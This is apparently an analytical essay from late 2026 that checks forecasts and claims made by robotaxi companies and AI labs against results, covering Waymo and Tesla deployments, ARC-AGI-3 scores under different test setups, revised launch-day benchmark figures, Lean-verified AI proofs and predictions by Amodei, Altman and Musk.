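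Regulation matters, but it can't be the main cause of the delay. Tesla runs most of its robotaxis in Texas and Florida because those states have few rules, yet it still had someone in the front seat in Austin at the end of 2025. If permits had been the main obstacle, companies would have deployed driverless cars widely in Texas years ago.

Removing the driver saves a wage, but the company then has to pay for sensors, depots, cleaners and remote staff. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California last quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's accounts, but Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, though other ventures contributed to that loss. Waymo is replacing its converted Jaguars with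 a cheaper vehicle, the Ojai, but had only about 300 Ojais in service in August, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, and by the end of October 2026 it was operating in 15 American cities. In California alone it completed 1,528,823 rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. City counts need care because Waymo usually opens a city twice. In Dallas and Houston, it began taking passengers from a waiting list in February but didn't open the app to everyone until August.

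Waymo's recent promises have a mixed record, which is better than the industry's old one. It said it would add Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and it did. It promised five more cities for 2026 and has opened all of them, along with several others. But in February it said that new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during the year, including London and Tokyo. It has since added roughly nine metropolitan areas to the six it was in then.

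The ride target looks worse. Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026* quotes co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana promising a million weekly trips by the end of 2026, and Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) repeated the target. Waymo was giving over 500,000 trips a week in April, and the investment research firm Sacra still put the figure at over 500,000 in early November. The deadline is still a few weeks away, but Waymo would have to nearly double its weekly trips to meet it.

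Waymo's miss is more interesting than Musk's million robotaxis because its target was a reasonable extrapolation of the trend. Sacra estimates that weekly rides rose from about 200,000 in early 2025 to 450,000 that December. Growth at the same rate for another year would have given 1.01 million. Extrapolating the measured trend beat the official forecasts for solar and nuclear power, but here it would have led a careful outsider to the company's number. Part of the shortfall comes from a pause of more than two months in freeway driving, during which ridership in California fell. Waymo also seems to have had fewer cars than it needed for a million weekly trips. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report that the company wants to expand its fleet from about 4,000 vehicles to 8,000 by the end of this year.

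Tesla started its service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and an employee in each. That October, Musk said it would have 500 cars there by the end of the year. By November he spoke of doubling the fleet, which Brooks took to mean about 60 cars. Progress then became much faster. According to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026), Tesla reported 380,000 miles without a supervisor in the car by late July 2026 and more than a million by 3 September. Outsiders took longer to be sure, and in late August *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) still treated unsupervised driving as uncertain.

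In November, Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla runs robotaxis without a safety monitor, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). Later that month, Kothari also listed San Antonio in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, and noted that drivers still supervise Tesla's cars in the San Francisco area. The fleet had passed 1,300 vehicles by December, according to a count that relies partly on crowd-sourced sightings.

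On 2 December, Tesla announced its latest figure, 10 million "autonomous" miles, but didn't say whether that includes supervised driving. If it does, the figure can't be compared with Waymo's 270 million driverless miles. Musk has also been selective in comparing the two companies. In October he declared victory after a week in which Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin, but Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo was driving seven times as many nationally.

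Waymo has its own interest in this argument. In August it called the idea of developing a driver-assistance system into a driverless one a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads the remark as aimed at Tesla. Tesla was already carrying passengers without supervisors by then, so Waymo can now be right only if Tesla's method fails to scale or proves less safe.

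### Scoring a sceptic

Sceptics also made dated forecasts. Brooks published some of the best known on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. He concludes that he did well and was, if anything, a little too optimistic.

Most of his forecasts are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, which can be wrong only if the event comes early. He also gives a latest date in only one of his forecasts about driverless cars, that a major city will ban human drivers from a sizeable area between 2027 and 2031. His high score is therefore partly due to the form of his forecasts, so we should look at how close his dates were.

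Brooks was very close on the early stages. He said a restricted driverless taxi service would not reach a major American city before 2021. Waymo opened one in Phoenix's suburbs in October 2020, so he was right unless suburbs count, in which case he was off by three months. He said such services would not be in ten major cities before 2025, and Waymo passed ten in 2026. He also specified that people would drive the same cars at other times, which hasn't happened. In 2018, when GM was promising a large urban service for the following year, anyone who believed Brooks instead would have planned much better.

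Brooks's forecast for the next stage did badly. He wrote that a service that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points freely, even within a limited area, would come no earlier than 2032. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had something in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early by his own reckoning. The delay ratio is at most 7/14, or 0.5, an undershoot about as large as GM's overshoot. Brooks doesn't count the forecast as a plain error, because remote workers help the cars and Waymo sometimes drops him a little way from his door.

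The objection about remote workers is fair only if it applies to everyone. If a service with human help doesn't count as driverless, Brooks's forecast holds, but GM has never kept its promise and its ratio of 2.2 is a lower bound. If such a service does count, GM was late by a factor of 2.2 and Brooks was wrong. Counting it seems to better measure what passengers and investors were waiting for, a car that arrives with nobody in it.

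Other sceptics claimed vindication too soon. After California took Cruise off the road, the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) called doubters "ultimately validated". But Waymo had kept driving throughout, and its ridership more than tripled the following year.

Brooks repeated the mistake with Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that its planned taxi without a steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment", and that he wouldn't be surprised if it never came. The taxi, the Cybercab, which also has no pedals, began carrying passengers in Austin that September. If "years" means at least two, the ratio of actual to predicted time is at most about a third. He could reply that a two-seater in a couple of Texan cities isn't a realistic deployment, but he would then have to judge the executives on his chart as leniently. Musk's record gave him good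 reason to doubt the announcement, but not to rule out a product that Tesla was already testing on the road.

He forecast that driverless taxis won't be in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and it is too early to tell whether he is right. Waymo lists 15 more cities as coming next, which would bring its total to 30.

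## AI labs' test scores and mathematical results, checked by outsiders

Driverless car companies mostly made promises about the future, which took years to fail. AI labs usually publish a model's test scores when they launch it, and outsiders can often run the same tests within days. The labs also announce solutions to mathematical problems, and a computer can check a proof without the lab's help. The same labs make both kinds of claims and have the same interest in being believed, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of that interest from the effect of how easy a claim is to check.

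### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

OpenAI's launch announcement of 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of them. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with a typical person.

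The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, published its own measurements the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation also measured 99.9%, but only with one of two test setups, or harnesses (the software, tools, instructions and computing budget a model gets during a test). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup.

The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface. A model can carry written notes from one move to the next, but it loses the rest of its private reasoning. The other setup, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, uses two memory features that OpenAI built for its models. The first keeps the private reasoning between moves. The second, called compaction, summarises a long session so that the model doesn't lose the early part.

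A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a similar gap in November, when it scored 100% and 70.3%. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports both figures from ARC Prize, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) confirms that the 100% required the provider adapter. The table also includes OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's 79% comes from another Mowshowitz post, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and its 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* doesn't name the setups, but the 97.7% must have come from a different one than the 79%.

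| Model | Standard setup | Setup with more memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 (public games only) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |

The choice of setup can change which model comes first. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by nine points on the standard setup and trails it by two in the last column.

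Both of Astra's scores are true. The 62.7% measures how well the model plays with only its own notes to rely on, under the same conditions as its competitors, so it is the number someone needs when choosing between models. The 99.9% measures the model together with memory features that OpenAI's customers can also use, which makes it a better guide to what an agent built on Astra could do. The opening of OpenAI's announcement leaves out this setup. Criticism would be fair if OpenAI had hidden it, but the company used documented features and the foundation published both results.

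Memory affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the provider adapter on and reasoning off, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than on the standard setup at maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000, presumably because a model that retains its conclusions doesn't have to derive them again.

The real error was made by the many journalists who compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from July. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard setup, and says the site's own launch coverage made the same mistake. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the standard setup, which is still an enormous gain for eight weeks. The standard scores are also more useful for tracking future progress. GPT-6.2 Astra improved by nearly eight points on that setup but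 had almost no room to improve on the other.

### An outside test that scored too low

OpenAI had complained about the standard setup before Astra came out. Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled the company, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the setup discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated a sixth as much output.

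OpenAI plainly wanted a higher score, but it had a good argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted it. He ruled out setups "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allowed general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost, though he saw "a potential parity issue" when different providers use different settings. So an independent test had made a model look weaker than it was in ordinary use, and the vendor was right to object. Outside forecasters underestimated solar power for quite different reasons, but in both cases it would have been a mistake to treat the number from disinterested outsiders as the safe one.

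The claim that Sol had beaten Anthropic's Opus 5, by 38.3% to 30.2%, is much weaker. OpenAI's figure for Sol comes from the public games. The Opus 5 figure is in the same ARC Prize list as Sol's 7.8%, so it almost certainly comes from the games that the foundation holds back. On the standard setup, Sol's score on the held-back games was 59% of its score on the public ones. If the same ratio applied with the new settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the held-back games and lost to Opus 5. This is only a rough guess, but it shows how readers can get the wrong ranking even when a company describes each number correctly.

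### From a score to a conclusion

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of Astra that people looking back would date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". ARC Prize considered Astra's result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", since the games have fixed rules and clear goals and the real world often has neither.

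Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, found much less improvement. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. That score matched Sol's and was five points below that of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. On coding, Astra was level with two of Anthropic's older models. The flat index doesn't contradict the ARC Prize result, because an average can hide a real advance in one skill, but it does show that the 99.9% was a poor measure of general progress.

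OpenAI's internal test and an outside test by Artificial Analysis both found that Astra hallucinates, or states something false as fact, less often than Sol. In OpenAI's test the rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%, a reduction of about two-thirds. In Artificial Analysis's test it fell from 92% to 51%, a reduction of nearly half. The outside percentages are much higher because that test counts only the questions a model fails to get right, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. The outside result therefore supports OpenAI's claim that hallucination fell, although a customer who expected one false statement in 25 answers could get more.

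### Numbers that changed on launch day

OpenAI changed several of Astra's figures after publishing the announcement. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page. FrontierMath, in the table below, is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and ExploitBench tests hacking ability.

| Figure | First version, 3 September | Later that day | 4 September |
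|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6% throughout, so its lead over Fable 5.1 went from 10 points to 20 and then to about 15. OpenAI replied that most tests have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, setup and run. That explains some of the changes, but hardly a ten-point drop in a competitor's score.

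Still, these revisions look more like haste than a plan. A company trying to make its new model look better would not have doubled the old model's ExploitBench score, and two of Anthropic's scores on a medical test went up. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, who works on such tests, told Forlini that scores often move in the last days before a launch because the model and the setup are still changing. He would like companies to say what changed whenever they revise a figure. Until they do, a lead of two or three points on launch day is very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

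Even a stable score can be too high if the company picks the best of several runs. OpenAI's page carried the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", where effort means how much reasoning the model does. For ARC-AGI-3, the draft that journalists received before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published figure matches the best result from the six effort levels, which came from a level below the maximum.

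The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose six runs of a test are equally good on average, and chance moves each result up or down with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Then the best of the six is too high by, on average,

$$E[\max] \approx 1.27\,\sigma$$

If $\sigma$ is 2 points, the published score is about 2.5 points too high. An error that size could easily put the wrong model first when scores are close, but it can't explain a rise from 7.8% to 62.7%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that such reruns, which the industry calls "benchmaxxing", are quick to do and good for marketing.

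Larger gaps appear when the company tests one model and sells another. In December 2024 OpenAI said its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, when no other model had passed 2%. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, measured about 10% when OpenAI released o3 four months later. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better setup or a different selection of problems. OpenAI had also changed the model in the meantime. Meta faced a similar accusation over Llama 4 in 2025 and denied it, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. Sol's 11.5% on ExploitBench had the same problem, because it came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

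### Missing results and leaked questions

A company can also mislead with accurate scores by choosing which ones to publish. EconoTimes (2026), reporting on Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, noted that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. The omission was awkward because OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work and its president had just suggested that Astra might be AGI.

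The omission may have an innocent reason, such as an unfinished test. But a company would normally publish a good result on its own test, and Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored about 80 Elo points lower than its predecessor on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. Elo is a rating system from chess, and a gap of that size means the older model would win about 61% of direct comparisons. Astra improved by about as much on long knowledge-work projects, so the overall picture is mixed, which readers could not have learned from the announcement.

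Labs also choose who gets early access to a model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the labs, complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that enthusiasts had seen the model in advance and sceptics had not. The model still impressed him, which makes his complaint more credible.

Leaked questions are harder to detect. Labs train models on text from the internet, and if that text includes a test's questions and answers, a model may do well by remembering them. Test organizers therefore keep some questions unpublished. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports top scores only on tasks it hasn't published. Some of these are "semi-private", because testers have to send them to companies' servers to test commercial models. Others are fully private and are used only to test programs that run offline.

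Holding questions back doesn't entirely remove the problem, because a model can learn a test's style from its public examples. The older ARC tests use grids of numbers in which each number stands for a colour. In its analysis of the 2025 results, ARC Prize described a Google model that named the right colours in its reasoning, although its instructions mentioned neither the test nor the colour code. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. It may not have seen the answers, but this kind of puzzle was no longer new to it, and the test is supposed to measure how well a model handles unfamiliar puzzles.

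It is hard to say how much this inflates scores. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the held-back ones, but the public games may just be easier. FrontierMath had a different weakness, because OpenAI paid for its creation and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed this only when OpenAI announced o3. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but outsiders had to trust both organisations on that.

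### Who decides what evaluators publish

An outside measurement helps only if the evaluator can publish a bad result. ARC Prize evidently could, since its 62.7% result appeared on launch day. Evaluators who work inside the labs, with access to unreleased models and confidential methods, have less freedom to publish.

In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators independence. On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people who knew about the talks, that the two companies had been seeking a large say over what evaluators could publish. Stan (2026) recounts in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both labs had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by the 8th. The companies feared that evaluators might expose trade secrets or take them to a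 rival. They discussed having staff watch the evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two labs at once.

Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when the cuts were large.

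The fear of losing secrets is reasonable, but a company could protect them without controlling the conclusions. OpenAI's described practice comes closer to this than a right of approval does, because readers at least learn that something is missing. Where a company can block a report, a favourable one carries much less weight, since an unfavourable one might never have appeared. Forecasters should therefore check the evaluator's contract as well as the score. Evaluators' methods also deserve some scrutiny, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found many questions about both their science and their independence.

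### From the Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

One early claim about AI solving open mathematical problems was misleading. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, keeps a website that records which of them are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, which the site listed as open only because Bloom didn't know about the papers.

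The mathematics in those papers was fine, and finding them was useful. But Weil was wrong to claim that nobody had solved the problems before. Checking such a claim takes a specialist or a thorough search, because it covers everything mathematicians have ever written. In this case the specialist responded almost at once.

Within weeks, Aristotle, a system built by the AI mathematics company Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean, a programming language for proofs. One of Harmonic's founders announced that the problem had been open for nearly 30 years. The proof was correct, but only for an easier version that Erdős had stated in a later paper. The harder version, from 1996, was still open.

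By January 2026 the claims were getting better. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, judged that AI had solved Erdős problem 728 more or less by itself. Nobody could find the result in earlier papers, though some contained similar results. Tao added that people had first had to reconstruct what Erdős meant by the question.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results, as Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) note in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to many hard problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. Many mathematicians considered the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about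 the distribution of prime numbers, the most important open problem in their subject.

People who run and maintain Lean certified the proof within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, later confirmed it with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A mathematician might sensibly have ignored an OpenAI executive's post about solved problems in 2025, but anyone who kept ignoring such claims on that basis would have missed the most productive year in the history of mathematics.

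### What a computer check establishes

The first version of the Riemann proof was 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read, but nobody had to read it because it was written in Lean. A Lean proof gives each step in enough detail for a small program called the kernel to check whether it follows from the steps before it. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof, whether the author is a professor, a student or a company about to sell shares.

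People still have to check that the final statement means what it should, and the announcement about problem 124 went wrong at this step. The statement is usually short. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, had contained a few-line definition of the Riemann hypothesis for years, so checkers could compare against a version that Anthropic had not written for this proof. A proof of 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, followed five days later, and Rubinstein's checks covered it too.

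Some critics accept that the proofs are correct but doubt that they are very original. Some suspect that AI mostly finds counterexamples, where trying a huge number of cases by computer helps a lot. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) tested this on the 300 open problems that mathematicians discuss most. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The suspicion is also hard to reconcile with the Unique Games proof. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction. A computer can't check her judgement, but she had no product to promote.

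Credit is harder to settle than correctness, because the finished proof would be equally valid if Alpöge had supplied most of the ideas. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". That account is generous to the model, but he works for the company that sells it. The same question arose with IBM's translation system of 1954, where Paul Garvin had done much of the work before the demonstration. A theorem is worth having whoever found it, but a forecaster wants to know how much expert help the next one will need.

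The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, face the opposite problem, in which people take credit for work a machine did. They say AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Every submission to their 2027 conference needs a video in which an author explains the work. Finding out who understands a proof now takes more effort than before, even though checking whether it is correct has become easy.

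### Why proofs need less of a discount than scores

The problems that make test scores misleading mostly don't affect whether a proof is correct. A lab that publishes only the best score from a thousand runs exaggerates the model's ability, but a valid proof is still valid if the other 999 attempts failed. Extra memory and better tools don't make an invalid step valid. If the answer was already in the training data, the result isn't new, as with GPT-5 and the Erdős problems, but that doesn't make it wrong. Once a company releases a proof as a Lean file, anyone can check it in Lean without the company's permission.

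OpenAI's and Anthropic's claims that their mathematical results were correct held up. The mathematical claims that failed in 2025 were about novelty and importance, which Lean doesn't check. The companies had at least as much to gain from a famous theorem as from a few points on a test, so if incentive alone determined how much they exaggerate, their mathematical claims should have been the least reliable. This suggests basing the discount mainly on how hard it is for an outsider to catch a mistake.

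On that basis, most test scores fall in between. Outsiders can check the results of the 2026 ARC contest almost as well as a mathematical result. Faisal reports that the winning score on the fully private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series, rose from 24% to 91% in a year, and all the winning programs are open source, so anyone can rerun them. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores are nearly as reliable, because the foundation measured them itself and published the setup and the cost. OpenAI's hallucination rate is among the hardest results to check. Reuel and Hardy found "barely any details about the evaluation" in the accompanying technical document, which doesn't give the number of questions.

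Even a proof that can be accepted without any discount can lead forecasters to the wrong conclusion about the model that found it. Labs rarely report how many problems a model tried and failed to solve, or what the successes cost. Skill at mathematics also doesn't guarantee skill at anything else. Mowshowitz wrote in November that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often can't work out what its user wants, and that most of the feedback he had seen was negative. Altman had conceded when he announced the model that OpenAI had more to do "on making the models nice to work with".

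## Predictions by AI company leaders against what happened

Unlike a published proof, a lab leader's prediction about what AI will do next year can't be checked until the date arrives, and by then people often disagree about what it meant. The exact wording matters a great deal, including qualifiers such as "may" and "plausible", which people tend to drop when they repeat a prediction.

### Amodei on who would write the code

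At the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a question about jobs using the example of programming, because AI was making so much progress there. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he thought that "in three to six months" AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that after twelve months "we may be in a world" where it was writing "essentially all of the code". The deadlines were therefore 10 September 2025 and 10 March 2026, though the "may" makes it hard to hold him to the second.

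Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant code everywhere, he was badly wrong. In January 2026, four months after the first deadline, Fortune (2026) put AI's share of code at about 20–40% in most businesses other than Anthropic. The Intelligibberish blog post *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) gives over 30% of new code at Google and 20–30% at Microsoft.

Amodei's prediction was late, but not by much, if he meant Anthropic's own code. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, charitably reads him that way. In October 2025 Amodei discussed the prediction with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, and several articles reported him as saying that AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code. Redwood Research thought this a reasonable summary of what he said, but doubted that it was true. According to Intelligibberish,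 Amodei later clarified that 70–80% of Anthropic's code was "AI-assisted", which is a lower number and a looser standard. By late January 2026 Fortune considered the prediction largely true of Anthropic.

If Redwood Research and Fortune were both right, AI's share of Anthropic's code passed 90% between seven and eleven months after Amodei spoke. The later date is weakly supported, because Fortune's evidence was Anthropic's statement that Claude had written almost all of Claude Cowork, a single new product. AI may well have written a smaller share of the changes to Anthropic's older software. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs, but that could still be well below 90%.

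The blogger jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, marked Amodei's claim false. One of her readers pointed out in the comments that the Anthropic reading isn't obviously the charitable one. Companies that write routine software might leave more of it to AI than a lab doing original research, but Anthropic has the easiest access to its own models and strong reasons to use them.

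The answer also depends on how one counts. Suppose an engineer and an AI agent produce 1,000 lines in a week. The agent writes 900 lines of test scripts that they throw away, and each writes 50 lines that go into the product. AI has written 95% of the lines but only half of the code they keep. For this reason jessicata rejects counting all lines and prefers to count only the code that large technology companies merge into their products. Her reader replied that the number of lines is still a natural meaning of "the code", and that, since the question was about jobs, Amodei may have meant 90% of economically useful code.

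He went on to say that a programmer would still have to specify what the software should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether the result was secure, so he can't have meant 90% of programmers' work. Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* (2026) accuses him of predicting in March 2025, October 2025 and January 2026 that AI would automate software engineering in six months. That doesn't match what he said in March 2025, though a deadline that keeps moving is a good reason for suspicion. Whether AI made programmers faster is a separate question.

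In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar but more carefully worded prediction. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's work on coding agents, and added that he didn't mean autocomplete. He thus specified whose code he meant and ruled out the easiest way to inflate the count, but only Meta has the numbers needed to check his prediction.

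### Altman on agents at work

Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) quotes Altman's January 2025 prediction more fully than most retellings do. Altman wrote that "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" during 2025, with a material effect on what companies produce. If "may" means a 50% chance, one miss is no evidence against him, but five misses out of five would be. If each prediction really had a 50% chance and they were independent, all five would fail only 3% of the time.

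The first half of the sentence came true during the year. OpenAI was selling ChatGPT agent, and millions of people tried it, although most soon stopped. The second half did not come true, judging by how little AI was used at work. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) gives the share of work tasks done with AI assistance at the end of 2025 as 5.7%, a figure that includes AI tools other than agents. So little use is unlikely to have materially changed the output of companies in general.

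By the autumn of 2026 agents were in wide use, so the first half of Altman's prediction was no longer in doubt. But in October Todd still saw no large effects on GDP or employment. The prediction could be defended as true of a handful of firms, since Altman didn't say "all" companies and agents have clearly changed how AI labs work. But his readers probably took it to mean more than that.

### Musk on AI smarter than any person

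In April 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI as well as Tesla, predicted that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. He based this on computing hardware for AI growing tenfold roughly every six to nine months, and on many advances in software. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the prediction in full.

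No AI system at the end of 2025 was smarter than every person in any ordinary sense. jessicata marked a version of the prediction "mostly false", and noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to grade. Grading it became harder after Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, because Musk's description now fits mathematics fairly well. Marcus objects that machines still struggle with many things that smart people can usually do, such as not making things up. A person who is brilliant at mathematics but unreliable about facts can still count as smart, but Musk's claim seems to be about intelligence in general, and in that sense it remains unfulfilled.

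Musk has since made new versions of the prediction. In 2025 he said digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year, and if not then "next year for sure". That deadline is less than four weeks away. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus says Musk has simply pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. The new claim isn't quite the same, because it leaves out physical work but requires superhuman performance at every digital task. If AI meets the original description only at the end of 2027, the 2024 prediction will have a delay ratio of about 2.2, still better than most of Musk's record on driverless cars.

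### OpenAI's research intern

In a livestream in October 2025, Altman said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It used "research intern" to mean a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

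OpenAI was on time by that definition. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI graded itself, using its own definition and measurements. The grade could still be right, but this is a good reason to check the measurements. Three weeks later, at OpenAI's developer conference, Altman left out the qualifications and said "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, 2026).

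Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily its researchers use agents. Pogorelec (2026) lists the main figures in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Agents put in 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour, up from less than one in June. By mid-August, the median researcher who uses coding agents was consuming over $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth over $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August.

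The Rundown AI points out that the workday figure measures how long agents run, and an agent can run all night without finding anything useful. The record number of experiments is also ambiguous because, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, available computing power grew substantially over the same period. OpenAI itself expects research progress to lag behind these numbers because research has other bottlenecks.

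The success rates are more relevant to the claim and less favorable to it. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. The success charts also exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents succeed at 50 tasks out of 100, fail at 20 and leave 30 uncertain, the charts would show a success rate of 71%, but the actual rate would be 50% if all the uncertain tasks had failed.

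Figures from November show how much agents' results depend on the task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

OpenAI's claim holds if an intern is someone who does assigned work with occasional help from a supervisor, and many human interns need more help than that. But agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, so the claim fails if an intern must be able to work alone for several days.

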